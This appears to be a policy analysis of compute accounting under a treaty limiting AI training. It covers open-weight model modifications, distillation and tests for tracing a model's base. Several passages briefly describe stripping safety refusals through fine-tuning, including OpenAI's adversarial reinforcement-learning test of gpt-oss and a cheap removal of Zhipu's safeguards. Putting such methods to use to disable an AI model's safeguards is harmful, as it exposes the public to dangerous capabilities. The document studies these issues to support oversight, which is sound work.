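| Regulate upstream developers | The rules cover a few companies with ample resources | Those companies cannot predict every modification, and regulators may have no power over the modifier | Duties on the releasing state |
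| Pass no new regulation, but clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance | Regulation stays narrow | Liability follows only after harm, and firms may ignore guidance | The general law of state responsibility |

Williams and colleagues would combine the options, with immediate voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. They also expect upstream duties to be necessary, because requiring safeguards achieves little if the next developer can remove them. A government that regulates upstream developers should therefore make them consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, identify which would be unacceptable, and add safeguards where feasible.

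They would add downstream duties only if modified models kept causing enough harm despite the guidance and the upstream rules. Even then, the duties would apply only to someone who modified an already regulated model. That person must also have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or had another reason to think the risk might now be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer or the use of a great deal of compute. The modifier would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable.

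This test would handle some cases better than the EU's one-third criterion. If Zhipu's model was already regulated, the test would cover whoever removed its safeguards for $4,400, however little compute that took. But if the regime started at 10^25 FLOP, the test would not cover Cursor's addition of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to Kimi K2.5, because Kimi K2.5 itself is below that threshold. That result would be unacceptable in a compute treaty, which exists to count large additions.

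The European Commission holds that an original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a large modification will change systemic risk. Williams and colleagues accept that upstream developers can't predict everything, but would still require them to try.

The two positions are compatible. A developer can estimate how dangerous its model might become with a given amount of further training, without knowing who will do the training or why. If a modifier goes far beyond that amount, the estimate is of little use, and only the modifier can test the result.

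The French developer cannot foresee how much compute others will add, but it can know almost exactly how much it used itself.

### Could publishing weights count as assisting a breach?

A treaty might not need a special rule for the releasing state if the general law already covered it. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the assisting state committed it.

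A claim against France would fail before those conditions were considered, because a private company published the weights and its conduct is not normally attributed to France. Suppose instead that a French government laboratory had trained and published the model, and that both France and Malaysia had joined the treaty.

*Knowledge.* The laboratory published the weights to the world, probably before the Singaporean company had rented any chips. French officials might have expected someone to misuse them. But under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state does not normally take on the risk that others will use its aid unlawfully. The commentary also requires the state to have intended to help with the wrongful act, which the article's wording does not.

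Past disputes have involved much more specific help than releasing a model's weights. In 1986 Libya held Britain partly responsible for an American air raid because Britain had let the aircraft use its bases. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. France would come closer to having given that kind of help if the laboratory learned of the illegal run and kept sending the company technical advice. Leaving the weights online would matter less, because the company already had its copy.

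Article 16 covers help that contributes significantly to a state's wrongful act, even if the help is not essential. Malaysia's wrongful act was its failure to supervise a data centre. The French laboratory performed about 96% of the computation behind the finished model, but although its weights helped the company train a model, they did not help Malaysian officials neglect their duties. The link would be much stronger if Malaysia's own science ministry had done the retraining.

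The assisting state is responsible only if the act would also have been wrongful had it committed the act itself. This condition is easy to meet if both countries have accepted the same limit on training runs. If France had stayed outside the treaty, it would not be responsible, and if Malaysia had stayed outside, there would be no breach to assist. The condition is harder to apply when each country has its own compute budget. Malaysia might exceed its budget with a run that would have fit within France's, and it is unclear whether the act would then have been wrongful for France.

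Article 16 could therefore apply to a government that knowingly gives a model to another government planning an illegal run, but it would hardly ever apply to ordinary publication. Even where it did apply, France would answer only for its own contribution, and the 2 × 10^23 FLOP would still count as Malaysia's. If the run would clearly have gone ahead anyway, perhaps with another free model, France would not owe compensation for the run itself.

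Drafters could go further by expressly banning assistance. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to assist anyone, including private groups, in doing what it prohibits. Drafters who copied this wording into a compute treaty would have to specify whether publishing weights counts as assistance, because otherwise rival states could call every open release a breach.

### Duties the releasing state could meet

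It makes more sense to limit the releasing state's duties to what its developers can do before or at publication. The treaty could require only due diligence for some of these duties, but others are simple enough for it to require a result.

#### Recording and publishing the base compute

France would record 5 × 10^24 FLOP once, and the entry would stay the same however often other people retrained the model. France would answer for the entry's accuracy, and if the developer's figure proved wrong, it would have to correct its ledger and explain the mistake.

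The developer would also publish the model's total compute with the weights, so that modifiers would not need a fallback threshold like the EU's. To be useful, the total has to include the compute used for any earlier model it came from, and the developer has to state whether it includes the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning.

Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, so competitors can use a compute total to work out roughly how many tokens the developer used. Developers might object that this reveals a trade secret, but disclosing the total harms them little compared with publishing the model itself.

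#### Testing how far others could improve the model

OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified a near-final version of the larger model as a well-funded attacker would. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with dangerous requests, and refusals fell almost to zero with little loss of ability. They also tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using specialist training data and tools such as a web browser.

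The training clearly improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The training made little difference to its hacking results. On average, the retrained versions still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider high-risk in either area. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the findings and agreed that the model had not reached the high-risk level.

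This is good evidence that a developer can examine modifications in advance, but it covers only some of the modifications relevant to a treaty. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that buys about 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor added more than twice the upper figure to Kimi K2.5. Wallace and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could not have trained a comparable model from scratch, which would be wrong for many governments.

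The result may not hold for other models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, so an attacker had less to gain from more training. Kimi K2.5 had more room to improve, at least on Cursor's own coding test. Training methods will also improve after a model is released, while its published weights stay available.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was limited and that they did not retrain the rival models they used for comparison. They also warn that a series of releases could each look acceptable compared with the last and still add up to a serious risk. A treaty would therefore need a fixed standard as well as a comparison with existing models. It might also require outside inspectors, because OpenAI designed the test, ran it and then decided whether to publish.

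The test is a training run, so the releasing state would have to record it. A run of 7 × 10^23 FLOP would add roughly 12% to the compute recorded for a model like Kimi K2.5. Under the broad reading of MIRI's draft treaty, that run would be seven times the legal limit for post-training. A treaty that required such tests would have to permit runs of that size.

#### Releasing in stages

Testing is worthwhile only if a bad result can delay publication. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if the model crosses agreed danger thresholds, and opening access gradually if the risk is moderate. They cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example. The company first let selected security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

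Z.AI helped write the framework, so its choice of example is not surprising. Staging gives a government time to act on what testers find, but it does not make the safeguards last. Tse and colleagues themselves report that current safeguards often disappear after a few steps of fine-tuning. They think removing hazardous material from the training data at the start is more promising, though OpenAI halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores.

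#### Licence terms

A releasing state could require its developers to put conditions in their licences. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an open licence may require users to credit the original developer and may include proportionate safety terms against uses that seriously endanger the public, but it must leave people free to modify the model. A licence that capped added compute would probably not count as open-source in the EU, so the developer would lose the open-source exemptions.

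Requiring modified models to credit their base model would help officials in the modifying state identify that base. But the requirement would be hard to enforce. Tse and colleagues note that conditions on an original model often disappear when people upload modified versions. The releasing state could fairly be required to make its developers include the terms, but not to guarantee that strangers abroad obey them. A licence term should not remove the base compute from the releasing state's ledger the way excluding the EU market can free a developer from EU duties.

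### When the developer knows its customer

Williams and colleagues list several other upstream duties, such as vetting customers and monitoring what they do, but concede that many would be impractical for open models. Most become practical when a developer supplies its model under contract.

| Duty | Published weights | Supply under contract |
|---|---|---|
| Record the base compute once | Yes | Yes |
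| Disclose the base compute | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model before release | Yes | Yes |
| Vet whoever receives the model | No | Yes |
| Limit the added compute | Only through a licence that is hard to enforce | Yes, by contract |
| Report later training | No | Yes, if the customer has to disclose it |
| Withdraw the model | No | Yes, if the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers |

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights, but in the statement that Willison reproduces, it also described Cursor's access through Fireworks AI as a commercial partnership. The partnership may have given Moonshot some knowledge of Cursor's plans and a chance to ask for compute figures. It gave Moonshot no real power to stop the training, because Cursor could have downloaded the same weights for free. It would be reasonable to require China to pass on whatever Moonshot knew, but unfair to count Cursor's 1.8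 × 10^25 FLOP against China.

If Moonshot had kept the weights secret and supplied them only to Cursor, China would have had much more influence. Its officials could have made Moonshot refuse the deal or write a limit on the added compute into the contract. It would then be fair to hold China responsible if it approved the deal knowing that it would lead to an illegal run.

The same developer can also hold both the releasing and modifying roles. A customer may fine-tune a model through the original developer's service without receiving the weights. The European Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made a modification, so the original developer might count as the modifier too.

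If contracts brought heavier duties, a developer could avoid them by publishing its weights and asking its users no questions. The reporting duty would therefore have to be light enough that companies still preferred to know their customers.

### What companies and governments wanted in 2026

American industry mostly opposed new limits on open models. Microsoft hosted a July 24 letter urging policymakers not to restrict them prematurely, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3 (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, arguing that they cut costs in many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). The savings are real, though companies that get free models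 have an interest in making this argument.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US government should support safer American open models because it would otherwise leave the field to China, whose developers make most of the capable ones. China would therefore lose the most if releasing states had to answer without limit for compute that others add to their models.

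In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance encouraging open source with security and "controllability". President Xi Jinping called for both in a July speech, though some observers took his call to encourage open source as a final decision. According to Tse and colleagues, a Chinese national standards body has asked developers and open-source communities to warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These duties apply at release and do not make the developer answer for later training.

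The American government has shown that it will act abruptly against closed models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order like this could not have recalled a model whose weights had already been published.

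Requiring permission before publication might also conflict with the US constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are a form of speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. Mandatory testing with a power to block release would therefore be harder for the United States to accept than a duty to record the base compute. The July letter defended open models because they widen access and give users more control over how they run them, and publishing a compute total with each model would not interfere with either benefit.

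## How can added compute escape every ledger?

Some of the training behind a model could go unrecorded even if every developer published an accurate compute total. Thresholds exempt small additions, which can accumulate. Developers can also merge models, enlarge them or train them on another model's answers, and the usual accounting rules handle all of these poorly.

### Eight modifications in a row

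Under a threshold rule modelled on the EU's one-third criterion, a state records nothing when its developer adds less than a third of the original model's compute. Suppose eight companies in eight countries take turns. Each downloads the previous company's model, adds just under a third of the compute already in it, and publishes the result. Each addition multiplies the total by almost 4/3:

(4/3)^8 ≈ 10

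If the chain starts from Kimi K2.5, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total reaches about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. China has recorded the first 6 × 10^24. The other 5.4 × 10^25, three times what Cursor added to make Composer 2, is in no ledger. The allowance grows with each company in the chain, so the eighth can add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

This assumes that the "original model" is the one each company received. If it is instead always the first model in the chain, each company can add only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total reaches about 3.7 times the base (1 + 8/3).

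| Additions so far | Total if measured against the model received (FLOP) | Total if measured against the first model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.07 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The European Commission's guidelines do not specify which reading applies to a chain. They treat a modification below the threshold as too minor to produce a new provider, which suggests that the first model still counts as the original. But a company probably knows more about the model it downloaded than about one several steps back. Neither reading closes the gap, because the criterion applies to each modification separately. On the looser reading, the second company in the chain takes the total past 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider.

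A chain like this is unlikely to arise by accident, because most modifiers add very little compute. Eight additions of 1% each would raise the total by only about 8%. But a group of companies or a government could easily afford to build such a chain deliberately. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, its eight additions would cost about $75 million.

One fix is for each developer to publish the model's cumulative compute and how much of it no state has yet recorded. Once the unrecorded part exceeded a third of the recorded part, the state responsible for the latest addition would have to record all the unrecorded compute. In the example, the first company's 2 × 10^24 FLOP would go unrecorded at first. The second company would add 2.7 × 10^24, bringing the unrecorded part to 4.7 × 10^24, and its state would record that amount. Every second company would trigger an entry,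 so no compute would be missing from the records after the eighth.

That state would answer for some training done elsewhere, but the developer there could have read the total before starting. If several companies retrained the same unrecorded model, the parties would also need a shared register so that only one state recorded the compute added earlier. This fix fails if someone renames a model and drops the total.

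The parties could instead add up the compute of related modifiers, such as companies with a common owner or the formal partners that Casper and colleagues would count as one developer. This method doesn't depend on a label that anyone can remove, and it would catch a deliberate relay, whose members together added nine times the base compute. But it would miss strangers who build on each other's published models, and one government would often have to prove that companies in several other countries had coordinated. The running total covers more cases, so it seems the better main rule, with the test for related companies as a backup.

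The added-compute rule avoids the problem, except for runs too small to report, because each of the eight states records its own company's training.

### Merging models from two countries

A developer can combine two models by averaging each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other. This generally works only if the models have the same architecture and descend from the same base, because otherwise the corresponding weights have different functions. Averaging two models the size of Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters each, takes only about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, as much as training one of them on eleven tokens.

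Suppose a company in State M trains Kimi K2.5 further on chemistry and a company in State N trains it further on programming. Each adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% of the base compute. A company in State P downloads both models and averages their weights. The result may have much of both skills, though averaging can also weaken them. Under the threshold rule, no state's ledger includes the 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, because the companies in M and N each added less than a third of the base compute and the company in P did almost no computation.

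The European Commission's annex on training compute does count both parents. A provider that merges models must include the compute used to train all the combined weights in the cumulative total. But the annex does not explain what to do about a shared ancestor:

- Adding the two parents' totals gives 7.8 × 10^24 + 7.8 × 10^24 = 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the systemic-risk threshold.
- Counting the base once gives 6 × 10^24 + 1.8 × 10^24 + 1.8 × 10^24 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under it.

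The lower figure is right, because Moonshot trained the base only once. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule barred developers from counting any training operation twice, and a treaty could do the same. Each model would then have to come with a list of the earlier models it was built from and the compute added at each step, because nobody can tell from two totals of 7.8 × 10^24 how much training the models share.

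The annex's rule for merged models applies to the cumulative total. It is less clear whether a company that merges N's model into M's has "used" N's training under the one-third criterion. Even if it has, 1.8 × 10^24 is 23% of the 7.8 × 10^24 in M's model, so the company in P would not become a provider.

### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's weights into part of a larger model, then trains the larger one. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which model expansion saved 20% to 76% of the compute. In one set of results, the enlarged models needed about half the usual compute, even though training the small starting model had taken just 1% of the total.

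The savings vary a lot with the method and the model. One method saved 44.7% on the language model BERT-Base but 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. The 76% figure comes from an image-recognition model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two language models. Later papers in the collection, from 2024, report savings of 33% and about 52%, so there is no clear upward trend. All these models are tiny by current standards, which makes the results weak evidence about a model the size of Kimi K2.5.

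Expansion does not escape the one-third criterion for long. Suppose a modifier doubles the number of parameters, P, and trains the enlarged model on d tokens, when the original developer used D:

A / B = (6 × 2P × d) / (6 × P × D) = 2d / D

The modifier passes one third after using a sixth as many tokens as the original developer, half the usual number.

Limits on a single model are more vulnerable. Suppose a treaty caps cumulative compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer wants a model that would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. If expanding a small foreign model saves half of that, the developer needs only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, including the compute used to train the small model. The inheritance rule does not help, because the total is correct and under the cap, and nobody performed the other 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

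Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold for expanded models to account for the compute saved. For the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, they propose 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. If a treaty similarly halved its cap of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer whose method saved 20% could build the equivalent of a model trained from scratch with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and one whose method saved 76% could reach 4.2 × 10^25. A better training algorithm might save just as much compute, so it is hard to explain why only expansion should lower the cap. Reviewing the cap for everyone as methods improve seems fairer than lowering it only for expanded models.

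### Learning from a foreign model's answers

Distillation is harder to record in a ledger because it transfers no weights. A developer puts questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities, but an inheritance rule would not count any of the teacher's compute as the student's base compute.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this is looser than the original technique, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible output. Commercial services don't reveal enough information for that. The looser kind is training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated.

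In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table uses the upper figure and assumes a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a student with 32 billion active parameters. Anthropic does not publish Claude's actual parameter counts or training compute.

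| Computation | Rough amount (FLOP) | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 10^26 | The teacher's state, when the training takes place |
| Generating the answers | 8 × 10^22 | Nobody |
| Training the student on the answers | 7.7 × 10^22 | The student's state |

Neither state counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. The teacher's state treats it as ordinary use of a finished model rather than training, while the student's state treats it as computation on somebody else's chips.

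A treaty could address this gap by following the EU's annex, which counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards the student's total unless the data is public. The treaty could then assign that compute to the student's state. The student's developer could not calculate the amount, because the size of a closed model is usually secret, but the parties could agree on a standard amount per token. The exception for public data is a bigger problem, because a developer could remove the generation compute from its total by putting the data online. The European Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic text from other public text.

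#### Should the teacher's training count?

The 8 × 10^22 FLOP is only a little over 1% of Kimi K2.5's base compute, but the teacher's 10^26 FLOP is large. If a country outside the treaty trained the teacher, and a company in a member state used the teacher's answers to train a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, members would record only the student's 5 × 10^24 under any of the usual rules. The EU's annex also leaves out the teacher's training compute.

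Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators either cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for students, on the assumption that distillation cuts compute by up to that factor. With a treaty cap of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the student's cap would be 2 × 10^24, a third of the compute Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Because developers now routinely use synthetic data, the lower cap could apply to almost every new model.

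Tenfold also looks too high as a general figure. Some of the evidence for it concerns students about ten times smaller than their teachers, and smaller students are often less capable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) weakly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, probably less than tenfold, for a broad range of abilities, and by much more for narrow skills. In its example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

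Studies that count the teacher's compute find smaller benefits from distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained small language models with teachers of three sizes. Distillation needed less data, but in two of the three pairings it used more compute than ordinary training to reach the same performance. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) tested a method in which the teacher corrects text the student has written. Across nine variations, no outside teacher trained the student as efficiently as reinforcement learning did. Only a copy of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning did so consistently.

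A stronger model may not be a better teacher. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites experiments in which enlarging the teacher or training it for longer stopped helping the student, or made the student worse. If a ledger counted the teacher's training compute toward the student, a student with a larger teacher would have a larger entry even if it learned less. These experiments used the teacher's internal probabilities, though, so the results may not apply to a company that buys text from a closed model.

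#### The dispute between Washington and Beijing

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies' advisoryned distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy and said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

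The agencies also allege that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Kimi K2 became Kimi K2.5, from which Cursor made Composer 2. If the allegation is right, some of what Cursor, an American company, got from a Chinese model came originally from another American model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, assuming it was built on GPT-4o with little extra training. If GPT-4o took about that much, a rule that passed all of its compute on to models trained on its data, and to their derivatives, would raise Composer 2's total from 2.4 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of that total would be training that the United States had already recorded when OpenAI did it.

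Counting the teacher's compute toward the student only when the teacher supplies a minimum share of the data would have the opposite result. The US AI Diffusion Rule ignored a teacher unless its unpublished data accounted for more than 10% of the student's training operations. Interconnects attributes 3.4 million of the Claude exchanges to Moonshot, or up to 85 billion tokens on its assumptions. That is under 0.3% of the tokens Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, far too little for the rule to count.

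China rejects the accusation. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique and said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes borrowing in both directions. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had made no firm commitments.

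The advisory says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this does not allege the government directed them. Awareness would matter mainly if a treaty barred China from permitting distillation.

Observers disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes it as essential to the rise of Chinese models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that its effect is oversold, and Chan told a House committee in April that it can improve models only to a limited extent.

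Interconnects gives the most useful technical reason for doubt. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which another model's answers can't replace the student's own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in that stage, and the student's developer still has to do it. But Interconnects also calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", and a treaty should treat it roughly that way. If distillation saved Moonshot a factor of three, Kimi K2.5's 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP without it, close to the 2 × 10^25 cap. Ignoring that saving would be a large error, but the parties are unlikely to agree on the factor. They could more easily agree to list a model's known teachers beside its compute total, without adding the teachers' compute to anyone's budget.

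### What a compute count misses altogether

Even a perfect ledger would be a poor guide to what a small modification does. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. For a student model with 32 billion parameters, that takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $1,100 of chip time, not counting the cost of generating the data. MIRI's draft treaty would require reports only for runs at least about thirteen times that size. The distilled models matched models that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute on one mathematics test, but only several times more on a science test, so the benefit depends heavily on the skill.

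*The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Some of this gain probably came from learning the required answer format rather than new ability, because a score so close to zero suggests that the original model seldom used that format. Still, training on questions and answers without the worked solutions raised the score to only 3.4%. On harder problems, training with worked solutions raised scores by at most five percentage points more than training on answers alone.

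Safeguards can change just as cheaply, as the $4,400 fine-tune of Zhipu's model showed. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo saying that distillation can also produce a model without the original's safeguards. A student model trained on another model's useful answers may not learn when that model would have refused.

A developer can improve a finished model without further training, and a ledger of training compute would not record the compute this uses. The developer can let the model work longer on each request, or have it try many times and keep the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. That is too expensive for a popular chatbot, but a government laboratory with a few important questions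 might pay for it.

Lowering the treaty's thresholds would not solve this. A single server with eight advanced chips could perform 8 × 10^20 FLOP in about three days, so a treaty that tried to record every such run would have to monitor a vast number of ordinary offices and universities.

Capability tests suit these cases better because they measure what a model can do, however its developer produced it. They could also cover refusals, which compute does not measure. But an inspector can test only a model that somebody hands over, and any later modification can make the result out of date. Testers may also miss an ability that a more skilled user would find. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, in which case the scores overstate the models' general ability.

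A compute ledger can give earlier warning than tests, because a government can learn of a large training run before there is a model to test. It also suits a budget meant to slow development, because chips and operating time are easier to count than a model's skills. A treaty on dangerous models would also need tests, including trial fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

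## How could anyone prove what was added, and to which model?

Outsiders reportedly traced Cursor's Composer 2 to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through a model identifier in the product's interface. According to The Decoder, the connection became public only after Moonshot employees had examined the model. Cursor could have removed the first clue by changing the identifier, so a treaty would need more dependable evidence.

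An inspector would have to establish which base model the developer started from, how much compute went into training it, and how much the developer added. The finished model's weights contain strong evidence of the base model's identity but very little about compute, so the inspector would also need records of the training.

### Tracing a base through the weights

Before training a new model, a developer sets its weights to random numbers. Training changes these numbers, but a pattern from them survives, even in versions that other people train further. Two models that started from different random numbers don't share that pattern, even if their developers used the same data.

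A developer could try to hide which base model they used by rearranging its weights. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections changes the file without changing the model's answers. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that undoes the shuffling. The test compares the numbers that the two models use to represent words and finds the shuffle that lines them up best. It then applies the same shuffle to some of the matrices that determine how much attention the model gives to each earlier word, and scores how similar the two models are.

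They tested this on 60 pairs of models in which one was derived from the other and 90 unrelated pairs, and made no errors. Unrelated models never scored above 1.5%, while sixteen further-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 all scored above 96%. One of the hardest cases was a coding model that Alibaba had made by training Qwen2.5-7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens. An older method could not distinguish it from an unrelated model, but the new one easily could.

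The sample is small, though. Only ten of the related pairs involved extensive continued pre-training, and detecting all ten is statistically compatible with a miss rate of about a quarter. The 90 unrelated pairs come from only 20 models, so they are a weaker check on false accusations than 90 independent pairs would be.

A treaty body would also want to know how likely a false match is. For models of the same design, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, can calculate this exactly. They pair each of the h units in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the other. If π(i) is the partner of unit i, they calculate the rank correlation:

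r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h × (h² − 1))

If one model derives from the other, each unit usually pairs with the unit of the same number in the other model, so r is close to 1. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random and r is close to 0. Statisticians know how r varies for random pairings, so they can convert r into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well.

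Zhu and colleagues tested 210 pairs formed from 21 models and found all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The test did not flag two models as related when they were trained on the same data from different random starts. The exact p-value is valid only if nobody has shuffled the model's units. A second test still works after shuffling because it matches two sets of measurements that any shuffle would have to change together. It also worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but its low error rate was observed in experiments and is not mathematically guaranteed.

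The largest additions documented in the two papers are about a third of the base model's training. One model in the second paper had received 750 billion further tokens, or 37.5% of the original amount, and Alibaba added 5.5 trillion tokens to a base trained on about 18 trillion. For Composer 2, Cursor added about three times the base model's compute. Much of that was probably reinforcement learning, which seems to change the weights far less than further pretraining does. All ten reinforcement-learning pairs that Zeng and colleagues tested scored close to the maximum. The tests would therefore probably have identified Composer 2's base if an outsider could have obtained Composer 2's weights.

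Nobody can convert a similarity score into an amount of compute. A developer could use a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning and leave the weights looking much like the base model's, while a round of pre-training that used less compute might change them more.

#### Which member of the family?

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes another test, which made no errors on a standard benchmark and is hard to defeat by deliberately damaging a model. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to two models' word representations until the models scored close to chance on a general-knowledge exam, and could still detect where the weights came from. They also found no link between Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

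But they cannot yet determine how members of a family are related, such as which of two relatives is closer to a third. That could matter a good deal for a ledger, because Kimi K2.5 took about twice as much compute as Kimi K2. Evidence that Composer 2 came from the Kimi family would therefore leave the base compute uncertain by a factor of two.

The tests also do not detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) distinguished models that had inherited weights from models that had only been distilled, though they tested small models. Such tests suit a rule about inherited weights, but they provide no evidence for applying a rule about teacher models.

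Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that researchers have mostly tested for lineage after fine-tuning, when it is easier to detect, and that this may give "a false sense of safety". A developer subject to a treaty would also have more reason to hide which base model it used than most developers whose models appear in these papers.

### When the weights are secret

If a modifier keeps its weights secret, as Cursor does, inspectors could run a weight test on the company's premises and take away only the score. Zeng and colleagues' test takes less than 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. The inspectors would also have to check that the weights they tested were the ones customers use, perhaps by comparing answers from both.

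Without that access, they would have to rely on the model's outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on models retaining recent training examples better than older ones. The test measures the probability a suspect model assigns to passages from the base model's training data, then checks whether it is higher for passages that came later in the base model's training. If the base model's developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no such trend.

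In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most 10^-8 for all but six. The method also worked on a model whose pre-training continued for another 2.3 trillion tokens, but the researchers had to query it with 256 million tokens to get a p-value below 10^-4.

But the tester needs to know the order in which the base model was trained on its data, and few companies publish that order. Moonshot could run the test on Composer 2, but the American government could not repeat it without Moonshot's help. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

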